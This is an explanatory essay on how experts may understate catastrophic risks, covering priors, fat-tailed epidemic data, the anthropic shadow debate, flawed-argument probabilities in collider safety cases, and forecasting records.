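# Why catastrophic risks are underestimated, underexamined and underreported by the people who study them

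## Four ways a catastrophic risk can be understated, and how to detect them

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic, extreme climate change, a large asteroid impact and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The narrower term "existential risk" means the chance that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its future potential. Scientists, officials and company researchers estimate these risks, and critics, many from the same fields, complain that the estimates are too low, come too late or are reported too quietly. Whether the critics are right depends on the hazard and on which failure they mean, because the complaint covers several different ones.

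Authors disagree about where a catastrophe begins. In *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda for worst-case warming, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) set the threshold at the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They called the loss of a tenth "global decimation" and acknowledged that both thresholds are partly arbitrary. *Title 6* of the U.S. Code sets no number. It covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and it limits existential risk to extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Bostrom (2013) also counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, objects to using extinction alone, because humanity must die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, and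 the catastrophe would be dying out early. Because the definitions differ, an official who reports a 1% existential risk under the US definition and a philosopher who reports 3% under Bostrom's may believe the same things about the world.

### Priors, expected loss and fat tails

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Suppose two engineers inspect the same dam and find a type of crack that is five times as common in dams about to fail as in sound ones. Before the inspection, one engineer thought that 1 such dam in 100 fails, and the other thought 1 in 10. After seeing the crack, the first should put the probability of failure at about 5% and the second at about 36%. Neither has reasoned badly, and their estimates differ because their priors did. When a catastrophe has never happened, there is little evidence to go on, so estimates of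 its probability depend heavily on the prior.

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. The legal scholar Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, equates a 1-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths with 100 certain deaths, and a 1-in-10,000 risk of everyone dying with more than 700,000 certain deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether to rank dangers by expected loss alone, but it explains why underestimating a small probability by half is a serious error when the loss is enormous.

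The tail of a distribution is its unlikely, extreme end, and a fat tail gives extremes more weight than a bell curve does. Adult height roughly follows a bell curve, so architects don't need to plan for visitors four metres tall. Floods could be different. Suppose that in some country each doubling of a flood's death toll halves its frequency. If floods that kill at least 1,000 people come once in ten years, floods that kill at least a million come once in 10,000 years. Floods killing between one and two million would then add as much to the expected loss as floods killing between one and two thousand. Climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, does have a fat tail. The best estimate is 3 °C. According to Kemp and colleagues, scientists have essentially ruled out values below 1.5 °C but still give an 18% chance to values above 4.5 °C, which is equally far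 from the best estimate.

### One hazard, four failures

Suppose the available evidence supports a 4% chance that a hazard will kill a billion people this century. The specialist who knows the hazard best believes the chance is 2%. This is **underestimation**, which means believing a probability or severity is lower than the available evidence supports. In her report to the government she writes 1%, because she doubts she could defend 2% to reviewers. This is **underreporting**, which means publishing a lower or narrower estimate than the one held, or publishing none. The ministry that receives the report accepts her 1%, but its rules treat any risk of 1% a century or less as zero. This is **underresponse**, which means accepting an estimate but acting as if it were lower. In expected deaths, the evidence supports 40 million, the specialist believes 20 million, her report implies 10 million,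 and the ministry plans for none.

**Underexamination** means studying a danger less, or later, than its likelihood and severity warrant. It has no percentage of its own in this chain because it affects what evidence exists. The specialist believes the risk is 2%, so she spends the next decade on an equally deadly hazard that she puts at 3%. Nobody makes the measurements that might have corrected her estimate. Those measurements might equally have cut the 4% to 0.5%, so a neglected danger is not necessarily larger than people think.

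A remedy for one failure does little to fix the others. The table assumes that the specialist publishes half of what she believes unless something changes that habit.

| Remedy | Failure it reaches | Specialist believes | Report gives | Ministry plans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% | 1% | 0 |
| Better statistics and forecasting practice | Underestimation | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Protection for authors who publish frankly | Underreporting | 2% | 2% | 2% |
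| Weighing expected loss instead of using a cut-off | Underresponse | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Money for new measurements | Underexamination | Depends on the findings | Half of that | Zero, if the report gives 1% or less |

No single remedy in the table gets the ministry to 4%. The outcome also depends on the cut-off. If it were raised to 2%, neither better statistics nor frank publication alone would change the ministry's plans, although the two together would still get it to 4%. An observer who saw that better statistics made no difference might wrongly conclude that the specialist had been right.

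Real agencies also have cut-offs, and Johnson shows how widely they can differ. US regulators of private business frequently act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. In 2000, a Department of Energy laboratory started up a particle collider after one risk model gave an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 (1 in 100,000 in a revised version) for the chance of creating a particle that could hypothetically destroy the Earth.

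### Why a quiet record settles so little

If the invented hazard has a 4% chance per century, a century will pass without it 96% of the time, compared with 98% if the chance is 2%. A quiet century is therefore only very slight evidence for the specialist's 2% over the better estimate of 4%. Even ten quiet centuries in a row would have a probability of 66% at the higher figure and 82% at the lower, if the chance stays constant. A weather forecaster who keeps giving rain half its proper chance will be found out within a few seasons. The specialist has only one trial, and the hazard probably won't occur in it whichever figure is right.

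So outcomes cannot show that an estimate was biased. Bostrom takes probability here to mean roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given current evidence. An empty cave is unsafe in this sense if you cannot tell whether a lion lives in it, so an estimate can be too low even if the disaster never comes. To show that an estimate is too low, a critic needs to know what probability the evidence supports, and outside an invented example nobody is given that probability. Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but added that they lean heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

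### Indirect tests

Researchers can still look for signs of bias by comparing past forecasts of measurable quantities with outcomes, private views with published ones, the amount of research on a scenario with its likelihood, and a model's assumptions with its known omissions.

Comparing past forecasts with what happened can reveal underestimation. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. AI progressed faster than either group expected. Across four results, including gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability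 of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and domain experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

These errors, underestimating the speed of a hazardous technology and expecting a protective one too soon, would both make a person think the future safer than it is. But they are only indirect evidence that forecasters underestimate catastrophic risk, because someone can underrate an AI system's mathematical ability and still overrate its capacity to kill people. The institute also found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks, so the better forecasters in this sample did not lean towards higher or lower estimates of those risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a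 rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and low probabilities score well on such questions in a short tournament.

Repeated forecasts can also show whether people learn. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2021–2023 experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that found the same underestimation of AI benchmark scores. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters kept guessing too low. People who forecast extinction have no yearly results to correct their estimates against, as benchmark forecasters do.

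To detect underreporting, an investigator needs a record of what experts believe privately and a record of what they say publicly. The oil company Exxon left both. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) judged 63 to 83% of its scientists' projections from 1977 to 2003 accurate, while the company's public statements contradicted its own science. Few cases are this clear. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 211 authors who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The median author expected warming to peak at 2.7 °C by 2100, which is also what models project under current national policies. This match is evidence against much hidden alarm, though only 23% of those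 invited replied, and the IPCC gives its emissions scenarios no probabilities, so there is no official forecast to compare with the private one. The survey did find a faint sign of reticence, in that authors thought their colleagues were slightly more optimistic than they were about reaching net zero and removing carbon dioxide, but not about warming itself.

Comparisons of this kind mislead when the two figures measure different risks. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% (Fortune, 2026). That estimate is consistent with a company assessment that rates a current model as low-risk, because Hubinger added that the danger did not come from present models, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Leaks have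 a different weakness because a reporter's sources are not a random sample of the staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, which establishes that the fear exists inside the companies but not how common it is.

One way to look for underexamination is to count how often reports mention each level of warming. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts in IPCC reports with a published probability curve for warming. At a carbon dioxide concentration of 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more had about two-thirds of the probability but just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a 10% probability and under 1% of the mentions. The gap depends heavily on the concentration assumed. At 550 parts per million, and without the special report on 1.5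 °C that governments had requested, coverage and probability overlap. The search also misses studies that label a hot future by its emissions scenario instead of its temperature, and it wrongly counts local temperatures and ice-age comparisons. The trend across successive IPCC reports is somewhat firmer evidence. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) found that the first four assessments gave about equal attention to temperatures above and below 2 °C, and that the fifth and sixth concentrated on the lower temperatures.

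The same method can compare whole hazards. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,437 documents that use the term "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". AI had the most papers, climate change was a close second, and nuclear war did not form its own cluster. These counts are a poor measure of how much research exists on nuclear war, because a nuclear strategist may never use either term. Research also should not simply follow probability, because a well-understood danger can need less new work than a poorly understood one that is half as likely.

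The remaining test is to list what a model leaves out and check how each omission affects its projections. Kemp and colleagues name several processes often missing from climate models, including greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost and carbon lost from the Amazon through drought and fire. Both would add warming, so leaving them out makes projections too low. The test shows the direction of an error but rarely its size, and it misleads if the list includes only omissions that push projections the same way. Kemp and colleagues accept that unmodelled negative feedbacks might dampen the most extreme outcomes. A model's inputs can also be too high. Wynes and colleagues note that the IPCC has indicated that its highest emissions pathway has become implausible, although Kemp and colleagues had pointed out that it matched cumulative emissions to date better than the other pathways did. A study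 that uses that pathway could leave out permafrost emissions and still project too much warming.

### The case that specialists overstate

Each failure in the invented example can also happen in reverse and overstate the risk. The evidence might support 1%, while the specialist believes 4% and the report gives 6% because a larger figure attracts money. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it, and an institute that exists to reduce a risk would struggle to announce that the risk is negligible. Jehn and colleagues found that a small subset of authors wrote many of the articles on global catastrophic risk, so apparent agreement across the field may owe much to a few convinced people. Some researchers also see alarm as useful. *Climate Endgame* argues that knowledge of the worst cases can spur action, and a sceptic may fairly ask whether people who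 think so weigh those cases neutrally. In AI, the suspicion is that warnings serve as marketing, since saying a product could end the world also makes it sound powerful enough to be worth buying. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's statement, felt it necessary to write "This is not a marketing stunt", a line PBS News Hour quoted.

The available evidence often fits both explanations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who were already worried were more likely to read them. To tell which, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after they studied the subject, and ideally choose at random who studied it. Even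 then, it might be unclear whether people changed their minds because the evidence was good or because it was presented persuasively.

### Caution and secrecy that are not bias

It can also be right to publish a low estimate, or none. The IPCC's refusal to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios is consistent with a reasonable concern, cited by Wynes and colleagues, that such figures would understate the true uncertainty. The specialist in the example hid what she thought by writing only "1%", whereas "somewhere between 0.5% and 8%" would have been both cautious and honest. One useful check is whether an author demands as much evidence for a reassuring claim as for an alarming one. The charge that climate scientists "err on the side of least drama" is that they demand more for the alarming one. Similarly, a ministry that accepts the 4% estimate but rejects a particular remedy because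 it would cost more than it could save is not acting as if the risk were lower.

Secrecy is justified when the withheld detail would help someone cause the harm. A virologist who finds a way to make a pathogen spread more easily has good reason not to publish the method. That reason does not justify withholding the conclusion that such pathogens have become easier to make, and it never justifies withholding that conclusion from the officials who could act on it. If the specialist had sent the ministry her 2% in a classified annex and published nothing, the public would have known less than she did, but the ministry would have had a figure above its cut-off.

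## How survival, short records and flawed models make disasters look too rare

The specialist who believed 2% when the evidence supported 4% could have made that mistake without being timid, hopeful or under pressure. Dividing the number of past disasters by the number of years usually gives too low a figure when the disasters are rare. Taking a calculation of a tiny risk at face value also usually gives too low a figure, because the calculation might be wrong. Some researchers have made a third argument, the most famous but also the weakest, that the record is distorted because people can only count disasters that left survivors.

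### What a record with no disasters allows one to conclude

If a disaster strikes at random, at a constant average rate of μ a year, the chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−μt). That chance is about 37% if one disaster was expected in the period, and 5% if three were. So a person who has seen no disaster in t years can reject, at the usual 95% level, any rate above 3/t. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

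The rule gives only an upper limit. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which puts that limit at about 3.7% a year. At that rate, another use within a century would be more than 97% likely. But 81 years without one would be even less surprising if the annual rate were one in a million. Dividing events by years gives an estimate of zero, which is too low if there is any risk at all. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided this by assuming beforehand that every annual probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which gives 1 in 83 here. Most of that estimate comes from the prior assumption, though, and the record can do little to correct it unless near misses also count as evidence.

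Longer records give better estimates of rare risks. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that fact alone to set an upper bound on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk had been 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been roughly one in a million. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the annual risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

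This method needs no list of hazards, so it covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover dangers our ancestors never faced, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no such guarantee for nuclear war, biological warfare or man-made climate change. Surviving a new technology for five years only shows, with 95% confidence, that its annual risk is below about 45%.

### The anthropic shadow

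There is an obvious worry about using humanity's own survival in this way, since nobody could have found a record that ended in extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned the worry into a formula. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe struck in some past period, and let Q be the probability that observers survive it. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 200 planets like the Earth. The catastrophe strikes 100 of them and leaves observers on 10. The other 100 keep their observers. That makes 110 planets with observers, and on 10 of these, or about 9%, the catastrophe lies in the past. In symbols, Bayes's rule gives

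P(catastrophe, given observers) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

Survivors who took this 9% as the chance of the catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the true chance to the survivors' estimate the overconfidence parameter, and it equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q. It rises to 9.9 if P is 0.01 instead of 0.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They concluded that people should place no confidence in historical estimates for any event that would certainly have killed everyone.

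They expected the bias to affect any hazard that could have wiped out our ancestors and whose uncertain rate scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares all qualify to some degree. Supervolcanoes are their best example, because the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago may have cut humanity to about 1,000 people. Evidence from beyond Earth weakens the effect, and they acknowledged that telescopic searches for asteroids now matter more to impact estimates than craters do. They also plotted known craters by age and size and found no very large young ones, but the plot would look the same if giant impacts were just rare, since the recent past is a small part of the Earth's history.

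Ćirković's earlier *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) raises the possibility that the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs had to be about the right size for humans to appear later. If so, humans would find such an impact in their past however rare such impacts are. The selection effect behind the anthropic shadow would then lead them to overestimate the danger rather than underestimate it.

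### Why the shadow probably disappears

The formula is correct, but it applies to people who already know P. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) explains that if they know P is 0.5, they should think a past eruption unlikely, given that they are alive, but still expect one in the next period with probability 0.5. Real forecasters know roughly what happened and want to work out P. Their long survival is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, because inhabitants of planets where they are frequent seldom survive for long.

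Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. Suppose a planet is either violent, with an eruption in half of all periods, or calm, with an eruption in one period out of 11. Either way, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The inhabitants look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. On average, survivors find one eruption in 11 periods on violent planets and one in 101 on calm planets. Among survivors, then, this record favours the violent planet by about 4 to 1, which is the anthropic shadow. But life lasts 11 periods on 39% of calm planets and only 0.14% of violent ones, which favours the calm planet by about 281 to 1. Together, these give odds of 72 to 1 that the planet is calm. A statistician unaware of the anthropic shadow who treated the eruptions like heads in 11 coin tosses would get the same odds.

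Thomas uses two examples to show that survival is only sometimes evidence. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from their ages, because he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, he would have learned a good deal. The shadow argument treats humanity like the centenarians the researcher sought out.

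Defending that treatment requires an assumption about observers. The simplest is that a person's own existence can never count as evidence, since nobody observes their own absence. Thomas challenges this by imagining a Martian whose life was never at risk from the Earth's volcanoes. She can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. An Earthling has the same geological records and differs only in knowing that he is the Earthling, and it is hard to see why that should change his conclusion about volcanoes. Thomas's own argument assumes that people should match their confidence to known chances without first asking how many observers each outcome would produce, which he accepts is open to dispute.

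Another defence assumes that there are so many inhabited planets that some would have survivors whatever the eruption rate. It also assumes that people should reason as if they had been picked at random only from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Under these assumptions, someone was bound to be in humanity's position, so humanity's survival is not evidence about the eruption rate. But nobody has a good definition of "the same stage" for a planet with a different biology, and if observers from earlier periods are also included, survival becomes evidence again.

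Researchers have not settled on rules for choosing such a pool. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) examines these rules in a related puzzle, the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to estimate how many humans there will ever be. A broader pool, such as all mammals, gives a more optimistic forecast. An estimate of volcanic risk would be of little use if it depended on a choice like that.

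Someone who accepts the shadow can still use the 200,000-year record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the record for this bias with models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In the simplest model, where that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the shadow raises their upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. If humanity had faced extinction every 1,000 years or so, the few lineages that produced scientists would have produced them early, and those scientists would find a record about 1,000 years long. The bias becomes severe only if scientific ability takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Thomas argues that there would be no bias even then, because surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

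### Short records and fat tails

A record that does contain disasters raises a separate problem, which has nothing to do with who survived. Suppose epidemics in some region follow this pattern:

| Deaths in an epidemic | Share of epidemics | Contribution to the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 |

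The true average is 37,000 deaths per epidemic. Suppose a historian has good records of 20 epidemics. There is an 82% chance that none of them killed a million people or more, and without one that large the average almost always comes out below 37,000. The median estimate is 19,000, about half the true average. A historian whose 20 epidemics include one of the largest kind will get an average above 500,000. These errors balance over all possible records, but each historian has only one record, and most historians' estimates will be too low. More data help slowly, and even with 100 epidemics about three-quarters of records give too low an average. Samples of adult height don't have this problem, because no one is tall enough to double the average of 20 people.

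In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) analyzed 72 epidemics that had each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few enormous epidemics caused most of the deaths. When they fitted a curve to the epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the tail was so fat that the average would be infinite if nothing limited the death toll.

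An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, but even the worst recorded epidemics fall so far short of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020 that the data look as if death tolls had no limit. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the death tolls so that the limit moved to infinity, fitted the curve there, and converted the result back. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, this gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw record. For all the epidemics together, it gave 7 million instead of 4.9 million. They call this corrected average a "shadow mean", a term unrelated to the anthropic shadow.

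How fat the tail is remains uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb estimate the tail parameter at 1.62, and the average is infinite for values above 1, but the standard error is 0.52, so the true value could be below 1. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve, whose average is finite, fits the full data set better than a power law, which has a fatter tail. The power law does as well only for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths. Corral also simulated 72 events from the log-normal curve, and they showed the same supposed signs of an infinite average.

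Corral's objection counts against an infinite average, but it doesn't show that the recorded average is right. The log-normal curve he fitted, with death tolls above 7.7 billion excluded, has an average of about 11 million. That is more than twice the recorded 4.9 million and higher than Cirillo and Taleb's corrected figure of about 7 million. Because the estimate changes this much with the choice of curve, neither figure deserves much trust, but both curves put the true average above the recorded one.

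The list of epidemics has its own faults. Cirillo and Taleb randomly varied every death toll by up to 20%, 10,000 times, and the tail stayed fat. That check doesn't account for epidemics missing from the list. Chroniclers were surely more likely to record a plague that emptied cities than one that killed 2,000 villagers, and every small epidemic they left out makes the average epidemic look deadlier than it was. Many of the tolls also date from before vaccines and antibiotics, but the world now has far more people to infect. The Antonine plague of the second century killed about 7.5 million people, and the same share of today's population would be 283 million.

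Ordinary uncertainty can produce fat tails. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a fat one, because growth compounds. Suppose a modeller expects one infection to grow by 10% a day for 100 days, which makes about 13,800 cases. If the true rate is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, there will be either about 2,200 cases or about 83,500, an average of nearly 43,000. The modeller used the correct average growth rate but reported less than a third of the expected number of cases. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that governments should never use standard epidemic models to decide on precautions. That seems too strong, since a modeller can run the model across the whole range of growth rates, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who reports only the run with the middle value.

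### The chance that the argument is wrong

For a disaster that has never happened, scientists may have no record to average and must calculate the risk from theory. Such calculations can give extremely small answers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an answer of this kind is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. Either the argument is sound and X happens, or the argument is unsound and X happens. The two cases cannot overlap and there are no others, so their probabilities add up:

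P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A calculation might put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If it is right, which is almost certain, that case contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. If it is wrong and the real risk is one in ten thousand, that case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about 100 times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

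The result depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument fails, as the same calculation shows with other values:

| Risk if the calculation is wrong | Total risk | Compared with the stated figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 100 times |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million | 2 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | no change |

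The top row is Ord and colleagues' own example. The correction raises tiny estimates because almost any alternative to one in a billion is larger. It barely changes estimates of ordinary risks, where a one-in-a-thousand chance of error might turn 10% into 10.001%.

One in a thousand looks too low as the chance of error in a long argument that few people have checked. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which found that about 6 papers in 100,000 are retracted. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, although lives depend on getting them right. These figures don't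 measure error in catastrophe estimates. Rounding errors seldom overturn a conclusion, but a serious flaw may not lead to a retraction either.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody in his day knew about. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The example closest to a catastrophe estimate is the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

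### Collider safety estimates

Particle colliders are the main test case for the anthropic shadow and the argument-failure formula. Critics feared that a collider might create a black hole, a lump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact, or a change in the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees gave what became the standard reply, that particles from space have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues objected that this survival doesn't show a vacuum change is unlikely, because nobody would be left to observe one.

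The Department of Energy laboratory with the 1-in-10,000 bound was running the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Johnson recounts that its safety report called that bound "a comfortable margin of error". By 2016 the laboratory had upgraded the machine and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. A separate 1999 analysis put the danger from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the limit it was meant to establish.

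In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the safety case was flawed because it relied on the Earth's survival without correcting for the anthropic shadow. They corrected for it using the ages of planets, and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right, the safety case didn't need this correction, and making it needlessly weakened the conclusion. By his calculation, the average wait for an event that sterilises the Earth's neighbourhood is at least 2.5 billion years with the correction and at least 4.5 billion without it.

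Whichever side is right, capable people published a faulty argument about the destruction of the Earth, and nobody found the fault for years. That is good evidence that P(not A), the probability that an argument is unsound, is not tiny. It doesn't support a large P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, because the estimated risk was negligible with or without the correction.

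A 2008 study made a stronger safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN by combining three arguments, each of which reduces some of the risk that would remain if the others were wrong. First, several physical theories imply that any black hole the machine produced would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, the black hole would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If that is wrong too, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed dense stars, but astronomers can see that such stars have lasted far longer than that would allow.

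Ord and colleagues still wanted further analysis. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, that means accepting a risk of about 1.5 in ten million that it would kill everyone. Even if the safety case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

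The method is hardest to apply here. When a proof of safety fails, the reader goes back to whatever probability seemed right before reading it, since the failure doesn't show that the machine is dangerous. A physicist who sees no plausible way for a collider to destroy a planet would put that probability far below 0.15%, but one who thinks unknown physics may appear at new energies might not. No existing data could settle the matter. The machine has run since 2009, with long shutdowns, but by the rule of three, 17 years without disaster exclude only annual risks above about 16%.

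Ord and colleagues anticipate the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no proof that this is safe is perfect. They answer that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks balance. They also apply their formula to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and that readers should accept a stated risk of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that their own figure of one in a million is right would still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

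### When the errors run upward

The same formula lowers high estimates. Suppose a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20%, but there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 2%. The combined estimate is 14.6%. So the possibility of a flawed model is a reason to raise a one-in-a-billion estimate and to lower many double-digit ones. Ord and colleagues also warn that modellers tend to reach the answer they expect, which is that a project is safe if they favour it and dangerous if they oppose it.

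Short records can also overstate a danger, often by a large amount, as with the historian whose record of 20 epidemics includes one that killed 10 million. This probably happens more often than it would by chance, because governments tend to order a study of a hazard just after it has struck. If a commission starts work the year after a great flood, its record will almost certainly include that flood.

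Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model's predictions for smaller and more common disasters to find out which way it errs. This check is sensible, but its use is limited for epidemics. Corral's curve and the power law lie very close together over most of the recorded range and separate at the most extreme death tolls, where there are hardly any epidemics to compare them with.

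## How prior beliefs and past experience lower an expert's estimate

Experts can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree because their priors differ, as the two engineers who inspected the same dam did. Suppose geologists detect a pattern of gas at a volcano that is 20 times as likely in the decade before a giant eruption as at other times. That factor of 20 is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Before the gas was detected, one geologist put the chance of a giant eruption in the next decade at 0.1%, and her colleague put it at 5%. Each converts the prior to odds, multiplies by 20 and converts the result back to a probability. Her estimate rises to about 2% (from odds of 1:999 to 20:999), while his rises to about 51% (from 5:95 to 100:95).

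A geologist is right to start with a low estimate of the chance of a giant eruption, because such eruptions are extremely rare. If she ignored their rarity, she would call for a city to be evacuated after every unusual reading. Surveys of AI experts show wide disagreement about risk.

### Counting the same doubt twice

The cautious geologist makes a mistake if she also discounts the evidence because its conclusion is alarming, since her prior already accounts for how rare giant eruptions are. If she decides that the readings can't mean much because giant eruptions almost never happen, and so uses a ratio of 2 instead of 20, she counts that rarity twice and ends with an estimate near 0.2%.

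She might have good reasons for a lower ratio, such as instruments that drift or a colleague who sampled only a few vents. Such reasons concern how often the pattern appears when no eruption is coming, which the ratio is meant to capture. If faulty instruments produce the pattern in 5% of quiet decades, the ratio cannot exceed 20, however persuasive the theory behind it is. A simple safeguard is to agree on the ratio before anyone sees the readings.

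Double counting does more harm as evidence accumulates. The table covers the case where the geologists have up to three independent findings, each with a true ratio of 20.

| Findings | Prior 5%, full weight | Prior 0.1%, full weight | Prior 0.1%, ratio cut to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 51% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 89% | 0.8% |

Experts who give the evidence its full weight end up close together, whatever their priors. The one who keeps discounting it hardly moves.

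Robert Oppenheimer's reaction to nuclear fission shows how an expert with a low prior should respond to evidence. Johnson recounts that Oppenheimer first rejected the idea that a uranium nucleus could split and gave theoretical reasons why it could not. Oppenheimer changed his mind after the experimentalist Luis Alvarez took him to a laboratory and showed him the signals on an oscilloscope.

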